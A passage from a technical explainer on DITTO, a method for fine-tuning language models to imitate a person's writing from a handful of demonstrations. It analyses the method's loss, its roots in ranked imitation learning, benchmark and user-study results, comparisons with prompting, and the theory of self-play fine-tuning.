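The other 888 pairs have only seven different winners, so each demonstration wins about 127 times. Because the rejected responses differ, these pairs contain varied information about what to avoid, but very little about the range of things the person might write.

For example, one prompt in the user study asked for a message to a friend about a recent film or television programme. The participant wrote about *Tenet*, using slang and plenty of capitals, and admitted to not understanding the plot after three viewings. A typical model sample would politely recommend another film. Pairing the two emails shows that the participant's is better, but not whether the reason is the slang, the confession or the choice of *Tenet*. A policy can increase the margin by learning any of these, and only the slang is likely to help with an email about a recipe.

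Comparing responses to the same prompt removes part of this confusion. Both emails are about a film because the prompt required it, so "is about a film" doesn't distinguish the winner from the loser. Details the prompt didn't determine can still cause confusion. More demonstrations reduce this problem, since a habit that recurs in seven texts on different subjects is more likely to belong to the person. Generating more samples for the film prompt doesn't help, because every sample is ranked below the same email.

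Inter-model pairs are the only ones in which a text outside the seven original demonstrations can win. For example, a later draft might use the participant's slang to discuss a film other than *Tenet*. If it is ranked above an earlier, more formal draft, the pair trains the policy to prefer the slang even when the text isn't about *Tenet*. This is the best argument for including such pairs, although it depends on the later draft actually being better.

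### Ranked demonstrations in robotics

The idea of ranking a learner's own output comes from imitation learning, a field that mostly studies robots and video games. One approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. A reward function that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal can still give very inaccurate scores to all other behaviour. It might, for example, give the same score to a robot that narrowly misses a cup and one that knocks over the table.

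Rankings can correct this. T-REX, which Brown and other colleagues published in 2019, uses demonstrations that a person has ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to give higher total rewards to the better ones, using the same logistic loss as the Bradley-Terry model. Policies trained on these rewards often outperformed the best demonstration.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for a person to do the ranking. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, much as SFT does. It then makes several worse versions of the policy by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. D-REX ranks these versions from least to most noisy, learns a reward from the ranking and trains a new policy on that reward. Features that become more common as the noise increases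 are probably bad, and those that stay equally common probably don't matter.

DITTO ranks its checkpoints the same way, but by training time instead of noise. A checkpoint that has trained for longer ranks higher, as a less noisy robot does.

Brown and colleagues also proved that a few comparisons can be very informative. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features and measure ambiguity by the volume of weights that remain possible. Each random comparison halves this volume on average, so ten are enough to remove 99.9% of it. The result requires comparisons that are random and correct, so it doesn't show that DITTO's 4,200 possible inter-model pairs could determine a person's tastes almost completely. Those pairs involve only seven prompts, and if the assumed order of two checkpoints is wrong, all the pairs between them come from the same faulty ranking.

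### Deriving the loss

*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations and rankings in one framework. It treats imitation as a game in which a reward player looks for a reward function that agrees with a set of rankings, and a policy player tries to maximise that reward. Many older methods only rank the expert above the current policy, but this framework also allows rankings between two imperfect behaviours.

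Shaikh and colleagues obtain DITTO by choosing an objective for each player. The reward player minimises the average of −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), and the policy player maximises the RLHF objective with its KL penalty.

Solving this game directly would require finding the best policy for each reward the first player considers. DPO's implicit reward avoids this step by letting that player search over policies instead of rewards. The result is exactly the DPO loss, so DITTO's novelty lies in adding samples from the policy throughout training, where ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. At a minimum, the set of comparisons should rank the expert above every policy. The set can also include other comparisons, such as inter-model pairs, but only if they agree with the person's true reward.

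DITTO also inherits from DPO a loss with no minimum. Sikchi and colleagues had used a different loss, which trains the reward towards 0 for the worse behaviour and towards a chosen number k for the better one, so the gap between the two rewards has a finite target, as in IPO. The DITTO paper reports that the choice of preference loss made little difference to the results, so it uses DPO throughout.

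### Can the model surpass its demonstrator?

Shaikh and colleagues offer a lemma on when DITTO can do better than the demonstrations, as a possible reason for its advantage over SFT. Write J(π) for the policy player's objective, which is the average reward of π minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Let π_opt be the policy that maximises it, π_D the policy that DITTO produces, and R the average reward of the demonstrations. The lemma guarantees that π_D has a higher average reward than R if

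J(π_opt) − R > β · KL(π_D ‖ π_opt) − β · KL(π_D ‖ π_ref)

The proof uses the fact that any policy falls short of the best objective value by β times its KL divergence from π_opt:

J(π_D) = J(π_opt) − β · KL(π_D ‖ π_opt)

Moving the KL terms in the condition to the left and R to the right gives

J(π_opt) − β · KL(π_D ‖ π_opt) + β · KL(π_D ‖ π_ref) > R

The first two terms equal J(π_D). Adding β · KL(π_D ‖ π_ref) cancels the penalty inside J(π_D) and leaves the average reward of π_D. The condition therefore reduces to

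average reward of π_D > R

This is the conclusion the lemma was meant to establish. Every step also works in reverse, so the condition and the conclusion are equivalent.

A numerical example gives the same result. Suppose the trained policy has an average reward of 0.7 and the demonstrations have an average reward of 0.6. If beta is 0.05 and the trained policy's KL divergence is 10 from the reference and 4 from the optimum, then J(π_D) is 0.2 and J(π_opt) is 0.4. The left side of the original condition is −0.2 and the right side is −0.3, so the condition holds by 0.1, the difference between the two average rewards.

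The lemma is true, but we can't use it to predict when DITTO will surpass a demonstrator, because checking its condition requires already knowing whether DITTO does. The proof also uses nothing specific to DITTO. It holds for a policy trained with SFT alone, so it doesn't explain why DITTO would do better than SFT.

The lemma derives from a more informative theorem by Brown and colleagues, which guarantees an improvement when the best possible performance exceeds the demonstrator's by more than the sum of two error terms. One term depends on the largest error in the learned reward, and the other on how much the learned policy's behaviour differs from the optimal policy's. Neither term can be negative, so the guarantee applies only when the demonstrator is suboptimal. This is a reasonable assumption when a person is steering a robot arm with a clumsy remote control.

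It is harder to reconcile with DITTO's definition of an expert. Shaikh and colleagues define the expert as the policy with the highest possible expected reward, which is why the demonstrations go at the top of the ranking. If the seven demonstrations reach this maximum on average, no policy can do better, so the lemma's condition can never hold. The condition could hold if the demonstrations happened to fall below the expert's usual standard, or if the person were not an expert in this sense.

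Someone who wrote an email in a hurry may prefer a model's careful draft in their own style to the one they sent. But if the reward is for sounding like the person, it is hard to see how a model could score higher than the person's own writing.

DITTO's training data would also be wrong if the policy surpassed the demonstrator. If a checkpoint began to write better emails than the demonstrations, for example, the online pairs would still mark its samples as worse and push the policy away from them. D-REX avoids this conflict because it never compares its final policy with the demonstrations. It learns a reward from worse policies and then extrapolates. However, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that this fixed reward may be wrong in situations that the training data don't contain. DITTO draws new samples as the policy changes, so its comparisons cover more of what the policy currently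 writes, but it still uses the demonstrations as the standard.

### Does each checkpoint improve on the last?

Inter-model pairs depend on the assumption that later checkpoints are better. Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, but they found that their models tended to improve, and suggest that the convexity of the two objectives may be the reason. A convex function has no false low points where an optimiser can get stuck. But the objectives are convex when the reward or probability distribution can take any shape, and generally not when a neural network has to represent them. Even a steady fall in the training loss would not rule out overfitting. In their own tests, performance dipped slightly at the second iteration and declined after more than six.

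D-REX's assumption that more noise always means worse performance has also been questioned. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) estimated the relation between noise and performance instead of relying on the ranking alone, and outperformed D-REX by an average of 87.5% on three robotics tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* also warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex domains. These results concern robots, but they suggest that an automatic ranking can be useful but leave considerable room for improvement.

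Zhang and colleagues object to DITTO's assumption that earlier checkpoints produce worse samples. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on a dataset of images that people had rated, and saved a checkpoint every 30 updates. When the reference was the initial model, test scores rose at first and then fell. An earlier checkpoint could therefore be better than the current model, and it would be a mistake to treat its samples as inferior.

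Their alternative compares how well the current model and the earlier checkpoint fit a preferred image from the dataset. If the current model fits it better, the checkpoint's sample counts as a rejected response, as usual. If the checkpoint fits it better, the loss changes sign for the sample, and the current model learns from both images.

This check would probably be much less useful with seven demonstrations. The policy has trained on the same seven texts repeatedly, so it will usually fit them better than an earlier checkpoint did, even if its emails on new subjects have become worse. An overfitted policy would therefore pass easily. Holding back some demonstrations would make the check more reliable but leave even fewer for training.

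The experiment is also only indirect evidence about DITTO, because image generators train differently from language models and the preferred images came from a large public dataset rather than one person. Still, the same failure could happen with emails. Suppose the policy starts putting *Tenet* into every message after the second round. The third round's samples will contain it more often than the first round's, and inter-model pairs will mark them as better. The pairs that were supposed to reduce overfitting would then reinforce it. DITTO limits the damage by keeping inter-model pairs to a tenth of each batch and training for only 40 steps.

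### From averages to single pairs

A sample from a later checkpoint may be worse than one from an earlier checkpoint, even if the average reward rises with every checkpoint. Suppose the rewards of two checkpoints follow bell curves with averages of 0.6 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The earlier checkpoint's sample will be better in about 36% of pairs, and DITTO will mislabel these pairs. If the averages were 0.4 apart, as they might be for a demonstrator and an untrained model, only about 8% of the labels would be wrong. Pairs with a demonstration are therefore likely to be more reliable than inter-model pairs, especially when the two checkpoints are close together.

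In less regular cases, most of the labels can be wrong. Suppose the earlier checkpoint always scores 0.5, while the later one scores 0.45 80% of the time and 1 otherwise. The later checkpoint has the higher average, 0.56, but produces the worse response in 80% of pairs.

Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond with Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. The function −log σ is convex, so

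−log σ( average gap ) ≤ average of −log σ( gap )

The gap is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DITTO assumes only a ranking of average rewards, and the left side is the loss for that ranking. The right side is the loss over single pairs, which DITTO minimises. For example, if the gap is 3 in half the pairs and −1 in the other half, the average gap is 1, so the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.68. Reducing the loss over single pairs lowers an upper bound on the loss for the averages.

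The inequality makes the procedure reasonable, but it doesn't correct the wrong labels. The two sides are equal only when every pair has the same gap. Training can therefore reduce the right side by giving all samples from the later checkpoint similarly high rewards and all samples from the earlier one similarly low rewards, regardless of quality, so good early samples lose reward along with bad ones.

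It is possible to work out what reward such pairs would teach if there were an unlimited number of them. Suppose a particular opening appears in 10% of the later checkpoint's emails and 5% of the earlier one's, while another is equally common in both. When the two openings meet in a pair, the first will come from the later checkpoint, and so win, twice as often as it loses. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces these odds if the first opening has a reward log 2 higher than the second. In general, the best-fitting reward is

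r(x, y) = log( π_later(y | x) / π_earlier(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

This reward measures how typical a response is of the later checkpoint. It matches the person's preferences only to the extent that the changes between the checkpoints were improvements.

The same formula applies to online pairs, with the person in place of the later checkpoint. If the person had written thousands of emails for each prompt, the reward would measure how typical a response is of that person. With only one email per prompt, a perfectly fitted reward would be very high for that exact text and as low as possible for everything else, including other emails the person might have written. DITTO relies on the short training run, the limits of the network and the fixed reference to keep the fit well short of that point.

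## How well does this work with fewer than ten demonstrations?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Shaikh and colleagues ran between late 2023 and mid-2024. They tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten from CMCC, a collection of emails and blog posts in which students give opinions on controversial topics such as legalising marijuana, and ten from CCAT, a collection of news articles. For each author, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2023, on seven of that author's texts and tested it on prompts from two or three others.

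They compared DITTO with six alternatives. Two of these, SFT and the self-play method SPIN, also trained Mistral on the seven texts. In the other four, which used only prompting, Mistral and the much larger GPT-4 each wrote with the author's seven texts in the prompt (few-shot) and without them (zero-shot).

GPT-4 was also the judge. It received a real text by the author and the outputs of two methods, and chose the output that was more like the author's writing. A method's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the other six methods that it won, so the seven rates average 50%.

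| Method | CMCC | CCAT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| SFT | 56.8 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
| SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Few-shot prompting, Mistral | 46.9 | 40.4 | 43.7 |

DITTO beat SFT by 15 points on CMCC and 9 on CCAT, and beat SPIN by about 20 points on both. (The paper's text gives the average lead over SPIN as 20.2 points in one place and 9.3 in another, but only 20.2 agrees with the table.) Few-shot prompting worked much better with GPT-4 than with Mistral, but GPT-4 still scored 18 points lower than DITTO on average.

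SPIN started from the SFT model but finished 8 points below it on average, so the extra training made the output worse. SPIN was designed for tens of thousands of examples, so this test is well outside its intended range.

The averages hide some variation between authors. On CCAT, DITTO had the highest win rate for nine of the ten authors. On CMCC it came first for only five, and few-shot prompting came first for three.

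Shaikh and colleagues also tried the base version of Mistral, which has not had chat training, to see whether prompting had done badly because that training fixed the model's style too firmly for a few examples to change. The base model did even worse, winning 9.4% of comparisons with DITTO with few-shot prompting and 10.4% after SFT. They suspect that a handful of demonstrations is too few to teach a model both to follow instructions and to write like a particular person.

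### How reliable is the judge?

To measure the accuracy of their judge, GPT-4, Shaikh and colleagues gave it 950 pairs of human texts from CMCC. Each pair had one text by the target author and one by someone else on the same topic. GPT-4 chose the target author's text 81.8% of the time.

If its mistakes were random, a method with a true win rate of w would have a measured win rate of

0.818 · w + 0.182 · (1 − w)

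DITTO's 71.7% on CMCC would then correspond to a true win rate of about 84%, and every gap between methods would be about 1.6 times as large as measured. Random mistakes can't explain DITTO's lead, because they shrink the measured gaps.

A consistent bias could still affect the ranking. Language models often favour text that sounds like their own, and the verdicts also changed with the wording of the judge's instructions. A preference for chatbot-like prose would probably have counted against DITTO, which is meant to move away from it.

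The judge also saw only one sample of the author's writing. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of GPT-4o, a newer model, on CMCC rose from 78% with one sample to 89.5% with five. Three people who did the same task with five samples were right 85.4% of the time, so replacing the judge with human readers might not have made the benchmark much more accurate.

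### What each part of the method contributes

To find out which parts of DITTO matter, Shaikh and colleagues changed one at a time and repeated the test on CMCC:

| Version | Win rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1 | – |
| No inter-model pairs | 68.1 | −2.0 |
| No replay pairs | 63.6 | −6.5 |
| All rejected samples drawn at the start | 57.3 | −12.8 |
| Reference replaced every round | 45.8 | −24.3 |

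These five rates average 61%. If the five versions had competed only with one another, the average would have been 50%, so their opponents must have included weaker methods.

Replacing the reference lowered performance by 24.3 points, about 12 times the drop from removing the inter-model pairs. Drawing all the rejected samples at the start lowered it by about half as much as replacing the reference. In that version, the pairs can't correct new mistakes that appear as the policy changes.

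The effect of the inter-model pairs is small and could be due to chance. The ablation results have no published error estimates, but in the main benchmark the standard errors for the Mistral-based methods on CCAT ranged from 1.6 to 3.1 points. Inter-model pairs also make up only a tenth of each batch, so removing them changes the training data very little. This experiment provides almost no evidence that the pairs help, despite the good argument for them in the previous section.

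The effect of replacing the reference is far too large to dismiss in this way, but the comparison may not have been fair. Shaikh and colleagues tuned their settings on one author from each dataset, and they report no separate search for the version with a moving reference or for SPIN. Each new reference resets the margin, so the same beta lets the policy move further in total, and the best settings could well be different. A larger beta or fewer steps might have recovered some of the 24 points.

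No later study appears to have repeated these ablations, so the direct evidence for a fixed reference with so few demonstrations comes from ten authors and one 7-billion-parameter model.

### More rounds, samples and demonstrations

Three other experiments on CMCC varied the amount of training and data. The results are relative changes in each author's win rate, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as a 10% increase.

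| What changed | From | To | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of sampling | 1 | 4 | +31.5% |
| Rejected samples per demonstration | 2 | 10 | +21.1% |
| Demonstrations | 1 | 3 | +11.9% |
| Demonstrations | 1 | 7 | +15.4% |

Extra rounds helped the most, although results dipped slightly, by 3.4%, at the second round. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the decline after the sixth round to overfitting. Extra rejected samples also made the results more consistent between authors, but using more than ten brought little further improvement.

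With a single demonstration, a model trained with DITTO reached about 87% of the win rate it had with seven. This may be because a single text reveals a lot about how someone writes. Another possible explanation is that much of what the model learns is to stop sounding like a chatbot, which it could learn from almost any human text. Training the model on one author's texts and testing it on another's would help separate these explanations.

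The choice of demonstrations may matter as well as their number. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate how well each author's demonstrations fitted together. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with DITTO's improvement over few-shot prompting. If the correlation covers all 20 authors, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 7% of the time.

Prompting may benefit from more varied examples. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave language models five emails by one person and asked for another. When they chose the five at random, a classifier put the right person among its top five guesses for 69% of the outputs. When they chose emails on the same topic as the new one, the share fell to 36%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the topic and style of emails can vary independently.

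Training on seven demonstrations took about 15 minutes with DITTO and 2 minutes with SFT. Most of the extra time went on generating samples.

### What people thought of the results

GPT-4 can judge whether an email resembles a person's writing, but not whether the person would want to send it. Shaikh and colleagues therefore recruited 16 people through Twitter for a user study. Each participant chose four email tasks and provided demonstrations for two of them, either from scratch or by editing a GPT-4 draft. They then compared the outputs of five methods on the other two tasks.

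DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures and covers all five methods:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 72.1 |
| SFT | 60.1 |
| GPT-4, few-shot | 48.1 |
| GPT-4, with a prompt the participant wrote and revised | 44.2 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 25.0 |

People's own prompts did slightly worse than showing GPT-4 their emails. This supports the idea that people can demonstrate a style more easily than describe it.

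The study was small, with 320 comparisons in total, 20 per participant. Each method appeared in 128 of them, and only 32 compared DITTO directly with SFT. The sampling error on each win rate is about 4 points, and probably more because judgments by the same person are not independent. DITTO's lead of 12 or 13 points over SFT is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study is still useful evidence because human participants and the GPT-4 judge both ranked DITTO first and SFT second.

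For the participant who wrote about *Tenet*, the DITTO model was asked to write an email to a friend about a new recipe. It produced a chatty message about lentil bolognese, including a joke about its spelling. The published excerpt doesn't mention *Tenet*, so in this case the model had not just learned to repeat the subject of the demonstration. The email also used far fewer capitals and less slang than the participant had. In the paper's example for the same prompt, few-shot GPT-4 raved about a "bomb-diggity recipe". Shaikh and colleagues say that few-shot GPT-4 tends either to sound like a chatbot or to exaggerate the person's style.

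### Four demonstrations or 500 labels?

A person could choose which of two model responses they prefer instead of writing demonstrations. One of the DITTO paper's authors tried both, writing four demonstrations (two inviting colleagues out for ice cream and two cancelling a seminar) and labelling 500 pairs of responses.

Training with DPO on all 500 labels did not improve on DITTO when both responses in each pair came from the original Mistral model. These pairs had poor coverage because neither response resembled the demonstrations, so the labels gave little information about the style the person wanted.

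The labels were more useful when the responses came from a model that had already been fine-tuned on the four demonstrations. Even then, Shaikh and colleagues estimate that matching DITTO would take more than 500 labels.

This experiment involved one person, who had helped to develop the method, and each win rate came from only 20 pairs of outputs. If two methods were equally good, the measured rate would typically differ from 50% by about 11 points. The number of examples also doesn't directly measure effort, because writing an email takes longer than giving a label. Still, 500 labels at ten seconds each would take almost an hour and a half, and most people can write four short emails in less time.

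### Forgetting how to code

Shaikh and colleagues noticed that some of their models refused to write programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." They then tested the DITTO model for one randomly chosen CMCC author on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original Mistral solved 31% of the problems on the first attempt, and the DITTO model solved 13%.

Because DITTO trains a separate adapter, its changes are easy to switch off. For each problem, Shaikh and colleagues showed the original model the demonstrations and asked it to choose between the specialised model and the general one. This brought the score back to 31%.

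The adapter still performs badly on code, so this remedy works only when the system can tell which tasks need the adapter. A coding problem is easy to distinguish from a personal email. A request to email a colleague an explanation of a bug would be harder to classify, because it needs both the person's style and the original model's programming knowledge.

### Comparisons with newer models

In 2025, two groups trained DITTO again and compared it with prompting newer models. In both cases, prompting often won.

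Cho and colleagues, whose first author also co-wrote the DITTO paper, used the same version of Mistral, the same two collections and seven training texts per author. They chose the ten authors in each collection whom their GPT-4o judge could identify most reliably, which raised its accuracy to about 97%. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each prompted model won against DITTO:

| Prompted model | CMCC | CCAT |
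|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 9.0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 42.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, zero-shot | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, few-shot | 74.0 | 86.5 |

Claude 3 Sonnet beat DITTO on both collections when its prompt included the author's texts. GPT-4o beat DITTO on the news articles (CCAT) but not on the students' writing (CMCC). Claude scored a suspiciously high 54% on CCAT without any examples, and Cho and colleagues think the articles may have been in its training data. The CMCC results are therefore more informative.

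DITTO's output was also distinguishable from the real author's writing. It won 25% of comparisons with the author's own text on CMCC and 10% on CCAT, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. Few-shot Claude won 43.5% and 53.5%.

Even these figures may overstate how well DITTO works. The fine-tuned Mistral models sometimes repeated themselves or left stray formatting marks in the text. Cho and colleagues discarded such outputs and resampled until they had five acceptable ones for each prompt, but an ordinary user would have seen the bad ones too.

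These results compare a small fine-tuned model with much larger prompted ones, so they don't show that prompting is better than DITTO on the same model. They still matter to anyone choosing between fine-tuning a small model and prompting a large one, especially since the strongest models today are far more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet.

Cho and colleagues also adapted DITTO's central idea to prompting. Their method, TICL, has the model attempt each writing task, compare its attempt with the author's text and explain the differences in style. It then adds the failed attempt and the explanation to the prompt. On CMCC, they measured how often the output beat the author's real text:

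| What the prompt contains | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The author's texts | 21.0 | 43.5 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| The same, with failed attempts and explanations | 31.0 | 54.5 |

Failed attempts alone added only 2.5 points, while the explanations added another 7.5 or 8.5. An explanation can specify what a preference pair leaves ambiguous, such as that the slang in the *Tenet* email matters and the film doesn't. However, TICL worked poorly on Mistral 7B, so it can't simply replace DITTO on small models.

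Another way to use the demonstrations is to turn them into a written description of the person's style. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) presents PROSE, which writes such a description and uses it to generate a text. PROSE then compares the text with the demonstration and revises the description until the generated text matches the demonstration or it reaches a limit on revisions.

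*HyPerAlign* (Gârbacea and Tan, 2025) compared DITTO with prompts containing descriptions of this kind, using the same training texts as the original benchmark. With these descriptions, the same version of Mistral beat DITTO in 67% of comparisons on both collections. GPT-4 beat DITTO in 97% of comparisons on CMCC but only 55% on CCAT. Even the Mistral result depended on a larger model, because a 70-billion-parameter model had written the descriptions.

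A more serious problem is that the judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, used the same descriptions as its criteria. Any method that followed the descriptions closely would score well, whether or not they captured the person's style. Gârbacea and Tan acknowledge this overlap and ran a version in which the judge saw the person's texts instead.

One of their examples shows how this could reward overfitting. It uses the ice cream emails from the DITTO paper, one of which ends with "Be there or be a melted ice cream cone". The description quoted this line as evidence of a humorous tone, and the prompted model then put it into an invitation to Thanksgiving dinner. DITTO's invitation was blander but did not copy the joke. Prompting can therefore reproduce the content of a demonstration too, without changing any weights.

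### Style or subject?

A model can also seem to imitate an author by writing about the same subjects. This is a particular risk in the CCAT part of the DITTO benchmark, where each prompt asks for an article that begins with the real article's opening. The outputs may have resembled the author's work partly because the prompt supplied the subject and some of the wording. All the methods had this advantage, so their ranking may still be right.

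*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that prompts made from a blog post's first sentence raised baseline scores by 28 percentage points compared with neutral summaries of the post's content.

Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that news articles are a weak test of style. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 400 authors. Each prompt contained a summary of the text to write, with or without five examples of the author's work. A classifier then compared the output with the author's real text and decided whether the same person had written both. The table gives the range across models for the share of outputs that passed:

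| Type of writing | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (CCAT) | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Reddit posts | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blog posts | 8–10% | 17–21% |

News articles passed almost every time even when the model had seen nothing by the author, so the classifier was probably relying largely on subject matter and the conventions of news writing. On blogs, where personal style varies more, five examples roughly doubled the pass rate but left it very low. Going from two examples to ten made little difference.

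Wang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. They argue that most people supply too few texts for fine-tuning to work and that keeping a separate model for every user costs too much. DITTO's results are evidence against the first claim, at least for the kinds of writing in its benchmark.

Prompting did even worse in the 2026 experiments on blogs. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation* tested Qwen 3 32B on 50 bloggers with four kinds of prompt, one of which included five of the blogger's posts. On a measure of authorship similarity, real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 and posts by a different blogger scored 0.626. All four methods scored below 0.626, so by this measure the model's imitations were less like the target blogger's writing than another person's posts were.

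Several researchers have tried other ways to separate an author's style from the subject matter. One prompt in *PersonalBench* (2026) includes three texts by other authors as examples of styles to avoid, along with statistics such as average sentence length. These texts serve the same purpose as DITTO's rejected responses, but people wrote them, so they can show how the target author differs from other people as well as from a chatbot.

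*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) uses only three scientific abstracts per author. In one of its methods, a second neural network predicts the weights of a LoRA adapter from the abstracts. The paper compares its methods with zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and ordinary LoRA training, but not with DITTO.

Other recent fine-tuning work has used far more text. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the work of 30 living authors, using an average of 583 times as many tokens as prompting. No published experiment appears to have compared DITTO with few-shot prompting on the same 2025 or 2026 model using fewer than ten texts per person.

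## How does self-play fine-tuning work, and how much data does it need?

Self-play fine-tuning repeatedly trains a language model on comparisons that include responses from its own recent versions. SPIN treats demonstrations as the preferred responses, so it needs no judge. With seven texts per author, SPIN scored lower than plain SFT on the DITTO benchmark, but Chen and colleagues designed it for datasets thousands of times larger. SPIN's theory helps explain why having only a handful of demonstrations is a problem.

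### A game between two versions of one model

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In each round, the latest model writes a response to every prompt in the dataset, and a new model learns to distinguish these responses from the dataset's demonstrations. Chen and colleagues compare this to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake data, such as images, and another learns to detect it. In SPIN, the same language model does both jobs in different rounds.

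The derivation begins with detection and generation as separate steps. Call last round's model π_t. Detection means finding a scoring function f that gives a demonstration y⁺ a higher score than a sample y⁻ from π_t:

minimise: average of −log σ( f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻) )

Chen and colleagues chose the logistic loss because it flattens out as the difference in score grows. Maximising the average difference would be simpler, but training could then push the scores of the samples towards minus infinity.

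Generation means finding a policy whose responses score well without moving too far from π_t:

maximise: average of f(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the RLHF objective with f as the reward and last round's model as the reference, so the solution has the same form as before:

π(y | x) = π_t(y | x) · exp( f(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

For an arbitrary f, a neural network may be unable to represent this solution. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only scoring functions of the form

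f(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )

where π is a policy that the network can represent. Substituting this f into the solution gives back π. Finding the best scoring function therefore also finds the next policy, and the generation step needs no training of its own. Substituting the same f into the detection objective gives

loss = −log σ( β · margin ), with π_t as the reference

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response, the model's own sample as the rejected one, and last round's model as the reference. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe each round of SPIN as DPO on synthetic preference data. DITTO's online pairs are built the same way, but its reference model is fixed.

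Chen and colleagues call the two methods fundamentally different, mainly because they start from different assumptions. DPO assumes that somebody chose between two responses and that the Bradley-Terry model describes the choice, while SPIN assumes only that the demonstrations come from a distribution the model should match. SPIN's theory also permits other convex, decreasing loss functions, which would not yield DPO's loss. Within a round, though, SPIN with the logistic loss does the same computation as DPO on the same pairs.

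### When does training stop?

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about an ideal case in which the loss is averaged over everything the demonstrator might write instead of over a finite dataset. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the demonstrator answers prompt x with response y.

The first theorem assumes that the network can represent p exactly. If π_t equals p, no policy has a lower loss than π_t, so training stops. If π_t differs from p, some policy has a lower loss as long as beta is small enough, so training continues.

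Training stops at p because the demonstrations and samples then come from the same distribution, so every pair is equally likely to occur in reverse. If a new policy has a scaled margin of 2 on one pair, it has a scaled margin of −2 on the reversed pair. The losses are 0.13 and 2.13, which average 1.13, while leaving the policy unchanged gives a loss of 0.69 on both. Because the loss is convex, no other change lowers the average either.

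If π_t differs from p, replacing π_t with p would give an average margin of KL(p ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ p), which is positive. When beta is small, this lowers the loss by roughly half of beta times the average margin. When beta is large, the loss might not fall, because the pairs with negative margins could raise it more than the other pairs lower it.

The second theorem gives the exact result of one round with the logistic loss, provided that the network can represent it:

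π_new(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · ( p(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )^(1/β)

Self-play fine-tuning raises the probability of responses that the model writes less often than the demonstrator does, and lowers the probability of those it writes more often. When beta is 1, the old probabilities cancel and the model matches the demonstrator after one round. A larger beta gives smaller steps, while a smaller beta makes the model overshoot.

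For example, take a prompt with only two possible responses. The demonstrator gives the first one 60% of the time, and the model begins at 50%. If each round minimises the loss exactly, the model gives the first response this often:

| Beta | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | almost 0% |

Each round multiplies the remaining gap in log-odds by 1 − 1/β. The gap therefore shrinks only if β is above 0.5. At β = 0.1, it grows ninefold and changes sign every round. Chen and colleagues interpret their theorem as confirming that SPIN converges. They do not mention this condition on β, but it follows from their formula.

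The experiments in the self-play fine-tuning paper used a beta of 0.1 for the first three rounds. Minimising the loss exactly would have made the model swing between extremes, so the good results must depend on stopping training well before the minimum.

### One demonstration per prompt

In a real dataset, each prompt usually has one demonstration. The following argument is inferred from the second theorem; Chen and colleagues do not state it.

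If the dataset is the only information about the demonstrator, p gives the demonstration a probability of 1 and every other response a probability of 0. The formula multiplies the probability of every other response by (0 / π_t)^(1/β), which is zero for any β. One round of exact minimisation therefore puts all the probability on the demonstration. An email's log-probability would rise from −40 to 0, and the model would output that email every time it was given the same prompt.

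A real network can only approach this limit, but with one email per prompt, the guarantee that the model will match the data means that it will memorise the emails. Matching the data would mean learning to write as the person does if the model were trained on a full distribution of their emails.

DITTO's demonstration pairs have the same limit. With a fixed reference, the formula becomes

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( p(y | x) / π_s(y | x) )^(1/β)

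where π_s is the policy that wrote the rejected samples. The factor is still zero for everything except the demonstration, so keeping the reference fixed does not remove the incentive to memorise. SFT also has its minimum at the same place.

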